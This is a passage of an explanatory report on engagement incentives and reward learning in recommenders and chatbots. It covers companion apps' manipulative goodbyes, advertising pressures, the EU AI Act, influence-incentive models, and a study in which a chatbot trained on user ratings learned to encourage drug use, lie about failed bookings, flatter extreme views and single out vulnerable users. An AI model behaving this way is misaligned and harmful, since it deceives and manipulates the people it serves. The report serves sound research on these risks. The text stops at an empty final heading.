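A platform that measures only time spent can't distinguish the second feed from the fourth, because both raise the average visit from 10 items to 13, even though one lowers the user's welfare and the other raises it. If the platform keeps adding hooks, visits get longer until *p* passes 0.833, when the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises time spent leaves the user with no benefit.

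Raising engagement can help the user up to a point, since gripping videos may also be better ones. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. Welfare then peaks at 6, when *p* is 0.5 and the average visit lasts 11 items. Time spent peaks later, at about 18.6 items, by which point the user's welfare has fallen back to zero.

The model defines a person's welfare only by the reflective self's view, which is open to dispute. It also assumes that people can estimate how much they will gain from a visit. Someone who underestimates how long the hooks will keep them there might keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

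The platform in the model means well, so the result implies that better motives wouldn't be enough to prevent harm. It isn't evidence that the profit motive causes the harm. A charity that re-ranked people's feeds with a browser plug-in would have the same problem if it knew only what they clicked. The profit motive still matters because a company that earns money from the time people spend has less reason to find out which kind of feed it has built.

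### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their usual feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

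The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, based on how much answers varied in the chronological feed. Participants rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher overall (0.06) but the political ones lower (0.18). The engagement-based tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 higher, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (0.17).

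Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. In Milli and colleagues' audit, users reported that this ranking served them only slightly better overall and gave them less of what they wanted in politics. This supports premise 3 for political content, but it doesn't show that the feed served people worse overall.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

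A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil ones from the other side. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that a recommender has shown them.

### Companion apps at goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a companion app as they would to a friend. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that the goodbye signals to the app that they are about to leave. A company that earns money from engagement is then tempted to delay them.

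De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then announce that it was leaving. They did this 200 times with each app. Five of the apps made an emotional appeal in 37% of their replies on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never did. (The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but the users were simulated.)

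The test doesn't show that the companies planned the appeals. On Character.AI, for example, users create the characters, and a language model may have learned from fiction to act like a clingy lover. But Flourish's replies show that such appeals are avoidable, and companies that profit from longer sessions have less reason to remove them. Some messages clearly come from the company itself, such as a Character.AI pop-up, quoted by UBC News, telling users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared".

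De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the appeals work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
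|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, hinting at one more thing to say raised curiosity but not enjoyment. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. The pushier replies made people angry, and some stayed to argue. In a sample of conversations that continued after an appeal, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that counts messages would record complaints such as "Sorry that's a little creepy" as engagement.

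The last column of the table suggests that customers punish clumsy manipulation but not the most effective kind, which participants still recognised as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. However, participants were reacting to one message from an imaginary app, and people might lose patience if they got the same hook every night.

Companies can also profit more directly from attachment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes users who hit limits on how much they could talk to their companions, and treats these limits as a way for platforms to charge for the relationship. A lonely person who runs out of messages mid-conversation has a strong reason to pay.

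### Retention and advertising in general assistants

The evidence for general assistants is more mixed. Meta openly trained its chat characters for engagement. But OpenAI said in its January 2026 advertising principles that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, that ads do not influence answers, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

A company can keep that promise about time and still want people to come back. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff the company faced severe competition. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. People return daily to useful tools as well as flattering ones, so the goal doesn't prove that anyone was willing to manipulate them. But if flattery brings people back, a target for daily use rewards the more flattering of two equally helpful versions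 of a chatbot.

Advertising adds to the pressure, because each further conversation with a user who sees ads is another chance to show one. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in early 2026. By 21 October it had expanded them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The ads appear only on the free plan and Go, a cheaper paid plan, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer daily messages.

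Advertisers may also want to reach people when they are easiest to persuade. OpenAI's *ad policies* define a category of personal vulnerability that includes grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. The company has designed controls to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. It is also testing ways for advertisers to measure how many extra sales an ad produces by comparing regions. If lonely people buy more, these measurements will give advertisers a reason to use whatever reaches them, unless the controls work.

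Outsiders can't easily check that they do, or that ads never affect answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who train the models.

Ads brought in about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue in August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*, and Anthropic had kept Claude free of ads. Such a small share of revenue is a weak reason to distort a product, but the incentive may grow. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide* reports, and public companies must report results to investors every quarter.

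### Outside parties who want to change people's values

A company that sells engagement doesn't need its users to hold any particular values, but other parties do care what people value. A government might want citizens to prize obedience, a sect might want converts, and even an ordinary shop has an interest in what its customers want.

Those who gain from manipulation needn't build their own AI system. Businesses run chatbots made by other companies on more than 10,000 websites, many for customer service, according to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026). Developers train the underlying models to put the business's instructions ahead of the user's. A customer who asks which mattress would help his bad back may therefore be getting advice from a chatbot instructed to sell the most expensive one.

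Some AI safety researchers expect a broader contest among many AI systems whose owners have opposing aims. Each owner could gain by shifting other people's values to suit the owner's aims, even if those people lost more than the owner gained.

These researchers think the attacker has an advantage because success is easy to measure. An attacker can check whether people now say they hold the new value, or have started doing things that benefit the attacker, and train a system to get that result more often. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model for persuasion worked this way with political opinions, though it added little to the persuasive effect of commercial models.

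Defenders have no such measure. Suppose a woman spends an evening talking to a chatbot and decides to give away half her income. She may have heard a good argument, or the chatbot may have exploited her guilt about being rich, and her change of mind looks the same either way. A protective assistant that blocked everything likely to change her values would also block the good argument. Cutting her off from other people would protect her from manipulation but also stop her from learning from them.

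Teaching people to spot manipulation may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised manipulative design still said it had influenced them.

The attacker's advantage is probably smaller for values than for purchases. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect on opinions had faded within months, so an attacker who wanted a lasting change would have to wait a long time to learn whether a method had worked. Someone who only wants a sale, or a vote next week, doesn't have to wait that long.

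Defence also becomes easier if the defender asks a narrower question. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* treats detection as a task for an outside auditor, who has to classify a business's chatbot from its answers alone. Whether the business told its chatbot to exploit customers' weaknesses has a definite answer, even when people disagree about whether an argument was fair. This approach helps against hidden sales goals but is less useful against a movement that argues openly and skilfully for bad values.

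People who are unsure about their values may be at a further disadvantage because they can't tell an AI system exactly what to promote and what to resist, as someone who cares only about his nation's glory can. They are still working out what matters and want good arguments to be able to change their minds.

AI systems that serve different owners might instead agree not to manipulate each other's owners. But the terms would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand, which favours those already good at manipulation. Another response is that preventing such a contest would be better than preparing for it. For now this is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the full contest it describes.

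### Why companies might want satisfied users

Companies also lose money when customers feel cheated. YouTube once recommended videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, then a senior engineer there, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it expected viewers to get more value from the site. It later began surveying viewers about whether a video had been worth their time, and trained a model to predict the answers of those who hadn't taken the survey.

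The company did give up a short-term measure for a longer-term one. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a measure like watch time can rise while welfare falls. The surveys come closer to measuring what viewers value, although Goodrow's account is the company's own.

Subscriptions can also give a company less reason to prolong conversations, because a subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, while the company pays for the computing power each message uses. Employers who buy an assistant for their staff want finished work and have little use for flattery. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that public complaints can outweigh good ratings.

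Companies that sell subscriptions still profit from renewals, and a user may renew because an app is useful or because leaving it feels like abandoning someone. Several of the apps in De Freitas and colleagues' test sold subscriptions. The threat of losing customers deters manipulation only if customers notice the harm and blame the product, and someone who has gradually come to prefer a chatbot to his friends may instead be very satisfied with it.

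The business half of premise 3 is therefore strongest for companion apps and feeds that depend on users' attention, and weaker for assistants that people pay for to get work done.

### What the law changes

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers a system only if all of these conditions hold:

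1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They cause someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion chatbot that keeps a user talking for another 80 seconds probably doesn't meet the last condition, though a regulator might argue that doing so every day for a year does. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts it will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, in which each conversation seems insignificant. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood for months without giving any single piece of advice that a court could cite.

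Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, but only if those vulnerabilities are due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The draft that Franklin and colleagues examined in 2023 also covered personality traits, which legislators later removed. Franklin and colleagues wanted the ban to cover the distortion of preferences too, but the final text still refers to behaviour, so it might not cover the slow changes they warned about.

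Rules written for companion chatbots are more specific. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. A California law in force since January 2026 has similar requirements. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Legislators dropped that provision, so the law leaves most of the incentive to prolong conversations in place.

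Lawsuits may affect profits more directly. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said the design of their platforms had addicted her as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict, which both companies disputed, doesn't bind other courts. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and the risk of paying damages in many of them gives companies a reason to reconsider these features.

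Chatbot companies may find it harder to blame users for what their systems write. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with a suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for claims that its design was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it was. Cases like this one involve children and severe harm. An adult who stays up a little later each night because a companion chatbot keeps prolonging the conversation would have little to sue over.

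## Why reward learning can favour changing the person

Training can favour a system that changes people, even if nobody at the company wants this, because a person may react more favourably after being changed than they would have otherwise. This is the training half of premise 3. The strength of the effect depends on whose reactions the developers count and over how many future steps.

### A model of a person who can change

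Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and one reward function that scores every step, as in the thermostat example.

People like Alice, who first asks for healthy food and later for fast food, don't fit this description. Carroll and colleagues therefore extend it to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

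- *S* is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of states the person's mind can be in. A single one is written θ.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T* gives the probability of each next world state and mental state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- $R_\theta$ is a reward function for each θ, which scores an action as the person would if their mind were in that state.

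An action can now move the person from one θ to another, after which the same action may get a different score.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. They define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art reward learning method would produce if developers applied it to that person now. This reward function therefore includes the effects of hunger, flattery and mistakes, and a change in θ isn't always a change in values.

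### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, or remains one. If it does nothing, he goes back to how he was. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions differently:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
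| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

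Most people would side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, and energetic Diana scores it at 100. Many people would be more sympathetic to energetic Diana, the changed person. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a designer can't tell from the numbers alone which version of a person's preferences to follow.

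### What counts as an influence incentive

People change without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if it changes how likely they are to pass through any particular sequence of cognitive states:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi)\;\neq\; P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

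Here *H* is the horizon. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the person as they would otherwise have been, there is no such incentive.

This definition is broader than the one based on diagrams, which requires the user's preferences to affect the reward. Suppose developers rewarded a system only for acting at random. The user's preferences would not affect its reward, but its random actions might still change the user. Carroll and colleagues deliberately count such side effects, because successful training will produce them.

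Whether Bob's system has an influence incentive depends on which Bob's scores the developers add up. A recommender that counts clicks as they happen takes each step's score from the person as they are at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100. By the next step he has changed, so each later theory earns 100. Doing nothing throughout earns 10 per step.

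| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Mixing the two actions never beats the better of these policies. For horizons of three or more, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

The total treats scores from two different versions of Bob as amounts on one scale. Someone could defend the result by saying that the converted Bob really is that much more satisfied, and that the original Bob would have given the first step −10,000 if he had minded enough. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and both versions could keep giving more extreme scores without limit.

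Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which maximising real-time reward means influencing a person who would prefer inaction both before and after the change. In their original state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the changed state, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and doing nothing on the last earns 185. The person might be someone who gives everything higher marks when excited. Training would then favour keeping them excited, although they would rather be left alone in either state.

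### Locking in the first preferences

A natural remedy is to learn the person's preferences once, at the start, and score everything by those. The system then gains nothing if the person changes and comes to approve of what it did. If developers learn from the original Bob, the best policy is to do nothing.

But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when his preferences are learned. Showing him a conspiracy theory then always scores 100 and doing nothing always scores −100, whatever Bob later thinks. If a friend talked him out of his beliefs, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answers.

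Carroll and colleagues describe how this could happen with a therapy chatbot. Developers fit a reward model to the current preferences of a user, Charlie, then train the chatbot to score well on that model over long simulated conversations. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

A system can also keep someone's preferences from changing by keeping experiences from them. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. Putting one onion in a pot would begin to change the player's tastes. A robot partner that maximises reward as measured by the player's initial tastes therefore gets more reward by blocking the player's access to the onions, even if the change would have let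 the two play better together.

Scoring by initial preferences can even favour changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. By his original preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The new Derek would score every step at −10. (Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and each either allows influence of this kind or makes the system very cautious.)

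### Why influence pays if the horizon is long enough

Converting Bob costs 110 on the first step, since the system gets −100 instead of 10. Each later step gains 90, because it gets 100 instead of 10. Two later steps are enough to repay the cost. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to a wider class of cases, under these assumptions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and each action has a certain outcome.
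2. The person has two possible cognitive states, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and starts in $\theta_0$.
3. The person moves to $\theta_1$ only if the system takes a particular influence action, which it is able to reach.
4. Once in $\theta_1$, the person can't go back.

Bob's example doesn't meet the fourth assumption, because he recovers when the system does nothing. It would if his conversion were permanent.

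Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state *s* and cognitive state θ. Let $s_1$ be the world state just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never change the person. The theorem's condition is that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

$$\bar r(\pi,s_1,\theta_1)\;-\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_0)\;>\;\epsilon$$

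If the system can earn more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a gain that grows over time. With finitely many states and deterministic outcomes, a fixed policy must eventually settle into a repeating cycle, so its long-run average reward exists. Consider a policy that reaches the influence action as quickly as possible, changes the person, and then follows π. It loses at most a fixed amount *C* in getting there, where *C* is chosen large enough to also cover fluctuations within a cycle. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average over any policy that leaves the person alone. After more than *C*/ε steps it is ahead of all such policies, so none of them can be optimal.

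The condition is easy to meet when clicks are the reward. The person only has to click more in one state of mind than in another, and the system has to be able to bring about the state with more clicks. But "sufficiently long" may be very long. If influencing the person first reduces reward by 100 and then adds 0.01 per step, it takes 10,000 steps to make up the loss.

The theorem also assumes that distant rewards count in full, whereas many systems discount them. With an endless horizon and a discount factor γ, converting Bob is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), and leaving him alone is worth 10/(1 − γ). Converting him is worth more only if γ is above 0.55. Engineers often use values much closer to 1, so discounting wouldn't normally remove the incentive to convert Bob, but it could remove the incentive to change someone if the gains came slowly.

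### Three effects of the horizon

Some researchers have recommended keeping horizons short, as Theorem 1 might suggest, while others have found incentives to influence people in systems that count only one step of reward. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of the horizon. It limits which kinds of influence a system can carry out in training, it determines whether the system has time to recover the reward it gives up to influence someone, and it determines whether later harm counts towards the total reward.

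One of their examples has all three effects. Suppose a feed can push a kind of video that a person dislikes at first, then enjoys, then tires of. (The story is invented to illustrate their numbers.) The first two steps of pushing each give a reward of -10, and both are needed to change the person's taste. The next steps give rewards of 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. The system has to choose one course at the start and keep to it.

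| Horizon | Push the videos | Leave the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 |
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person's taste. With two to five steps it can, but doing so doesn't increase the total reward. Changing the person's taste gives a higher total only with a horizon of six to 15 steps. From 16 steps, the total includes enough of the person's later boredom that leaving them alone again gives more reward.

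A myopic system, which maximises only its immediate reward, can favour clickbait. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a misleading headline gets a better immediate reaction than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives a reward of 3 for clickbait and 2 for news, while a permanently disillusioned user gives 0 for clickbait and 1 for news. The myopic system starts with clickbait, because 3 is more than 2. The user then stops trusting it, so the most it can get is 1 per step, by showing news. Over ten steps its rewards total 12, while a system that showed only news would get 20.

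A system that optimises only for the next click can still leave the user disillusioned as a side effect, so myopia doesn't guarantee safety. Chatbots trained to produce the best single answer are myopic in the same way, if each answer counts as one step. A flattering answer can therefore be optimal regardless of its effect on the user over a year.

A longer horizon would remove the incentive for clickbait, except perhaps at the final step, where there is no later reward to lose. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also encourage habit-forming recommendations. Carroll and colleagues present this case as hypothetical, and add that nobody has established whether real recommenders built with reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

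It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues point out that YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video by predicting how much watching it would produce over the whole session. This looks myopic because the system considered only one choice at a time, but the length of a session also depends on what the system recommends next. If engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, collect new data and retrain it, each round improves the choices by taking into account what the previous version recommended afterwards. With accurate predictions and a stable set of users, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

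### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training method could undo myopia without changing the reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the data it will receive later. For example, a recommender might make its users' tastes more predictable, or drive away the users it predicts badly. Some of these shifts are welcome, such as when a good collision alarm causes drivers to brake and so makes its own predictions false.

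Krueger and colleagues built simple tests in which a learner could give up reward now to gain more later. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it should ignore the later point and defect every time. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test, because training has rewarded it for giving up immediate reward to gain more later. A recommender might do the same by changing its users in ways that raise its later reward.

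Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, many agents cooperated, especially when the intervals were short. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward. But an agent that had happened to cooperate was benefiting from its earlier moves at selection, so it was more likely to be copied.

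A supervised learning test gave a similar result. A program had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for the second number stopped the first from varying in the next round, which made it easier to predict. Ordinary training did not produce this behaviour, but population-based training often did.

This can also happen without selection between learners. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates just after cooperating and defects just after defecting, so its estimate for cooperation includes points that its previous move earned. This failure occurred only with a specially chosen starting point. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

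Krueger and colleagues propose a fix called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. If an agent gives up reward to improve its situation, the next agent gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours that behaviour. In the simple tests, context swapping brought cooperation close to its level without population-based training, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population.

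The fix didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the simulation barely affected the drift. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies had developed different groups of users, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

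The simulation by Krueger and colleagues shows that the choice of training method can increase the drift even when developers keep the same measure of success. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed earns the most is making a similar selection. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how easily real people change.

### An incentive is not a behaviour

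Theorem 1 is about optimal policies, but no real system is optimal. To act on an incentive, a system has to find the strategy that improves its performance during training. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish three stages. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner does behave that way.

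Bob's case shows how a learner could miss the strategy. The first conspiracy theory earns −100, so a system that tried it once might never try it again. If a learner picks that action at random one time in 100 and compares only complete runs of three steps, it will find the profitable sequence about once in a million runs. Learners that build up estimates step by step depend less on luck. So does a platform with 100 million users, because one run on each user would produce the sequence about 100 times.

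The objection is right that an incentive doesn't show that any particular recommender manipulates its users. But it is less reassuring about future systems, because stronger learners are more likely to find whatever strategy their reward favours. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and less drift among those below it. Experiments with chatbots can test more directly whether trained systems find such strategies.

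The model also matches real products only loosely. To match existing training methods to the objectives in their model, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system's data about a user reveal the user's cognitive state, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers all the relevant states. Real training doesn't fully meet these assumptions, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this makes it safer. In practice, a reward model blends the reactions of many people in many moods, and this blend is unlikely to balance a person's earlier and later preferences correctly by accident.

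### Doing nothing as a baseline

A more basic objection is that inaction has no clear meaning for many AI systems. A recommender that does nothing shows an empty page. Researchers who study feeds have compared them with chronological order, random recommendations, a different recommender or no platform at all, and the answer can depend on the baseline. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, showing news would count as influencing people.

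The problem gets worse as people use more AI. If Bob stopped using one assistant, he would still be exposed to his feeds, his search engine and friends who use assistants of their own. Even the original Bob may be the product of ten years of recommendations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from one person's preferences to a whole population's, where such effects could spread between people.

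*Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures influence against a chosen reference policy, which need not be inaction. Under this approach, the right reference depends on people's culture and stage of development, and it is minimal intervention only in some contexts. This flexibility suits a tutor or a therapist better than a fixed baseline of inaction, since people go to them to change. But someone has to choose the reference, and a company that compared each version of its feed with the previous one could report a small influence every year while its users changed a great deal over ten years.

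The objection is weaker against the claim about training. Under real-time reward with a horizon of three, converting Bob earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, whichever baseline a researcher picks, so training favours the policy that converts him. The baseline determines only whether that policy counts as influence. A developer who can't settle on a baseline can still ask what kind of person each policy tends to produce, and whether producing that kind earns more reward.

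## What happens when systems are trained on approval

An incentive to manipulate people does harm only if a system learns to act on it during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the first detailed test of this with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and it learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and agree with extreme political views.

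### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, freely available model that Meta had already trained to be safe. At the start, it behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and other language models played the users and decided how those users would rate each reply. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges.

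Standard RLHF needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one reply. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate collections of liked and disliked replies. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users and was then trained to produce more replies like those they liked and fewer like those they disliked. The researchers repeated this with the updated chatbot until its ratings stopped rising.

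| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, and sometimes to advise on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
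| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot picked up these habits within a few rounds. This weakens the hope that real learners will fail to discover manipulative strategies because they rarely try them. Williams and colleagues suggest that training built on subtle differences between the chatbot's ordinary replies, so it didn't have to produce a fully manipulative one by chance.

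In the therapy and politics settings, users reward the chatbot for endorsing a wish or opinion they already have. In the booking setting, the chatbot instead exploits users' ignorance. They can't see the error message, so even a careful user would give a thumbs-up to a confirmation that looks real.

The advice setting comes closest to changing the person. The user is undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who try it have a good experience and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by persuading them to try it, much as the system in Carroll and colleagues' example gains by converting Bob. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. It also changes the user's action and mood, not their values.

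### Targeting two users in a hundred

Many people who tell a therapist about a drug problem would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users rewarded encouragement. The background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

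An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 10 and honest advice 2, while everyone else rates encouragement 1 and honest advice 8.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.88 |
| Encourage only the vulnerable | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.04 |

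Targeting adds only 0.16 to the average, but it carries no penalty, so an optimiser that can tell the two groups apart will keep it. A developer who looks only at the average would see a slight improvement.

The chatbot could tell users apart without an explicit label. Williams and colleagues got similar results when the notes no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible. Commercial chatbots that remember past conversations may have many indirect cues about which users are vulnerable.

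### Safeguards that backfired

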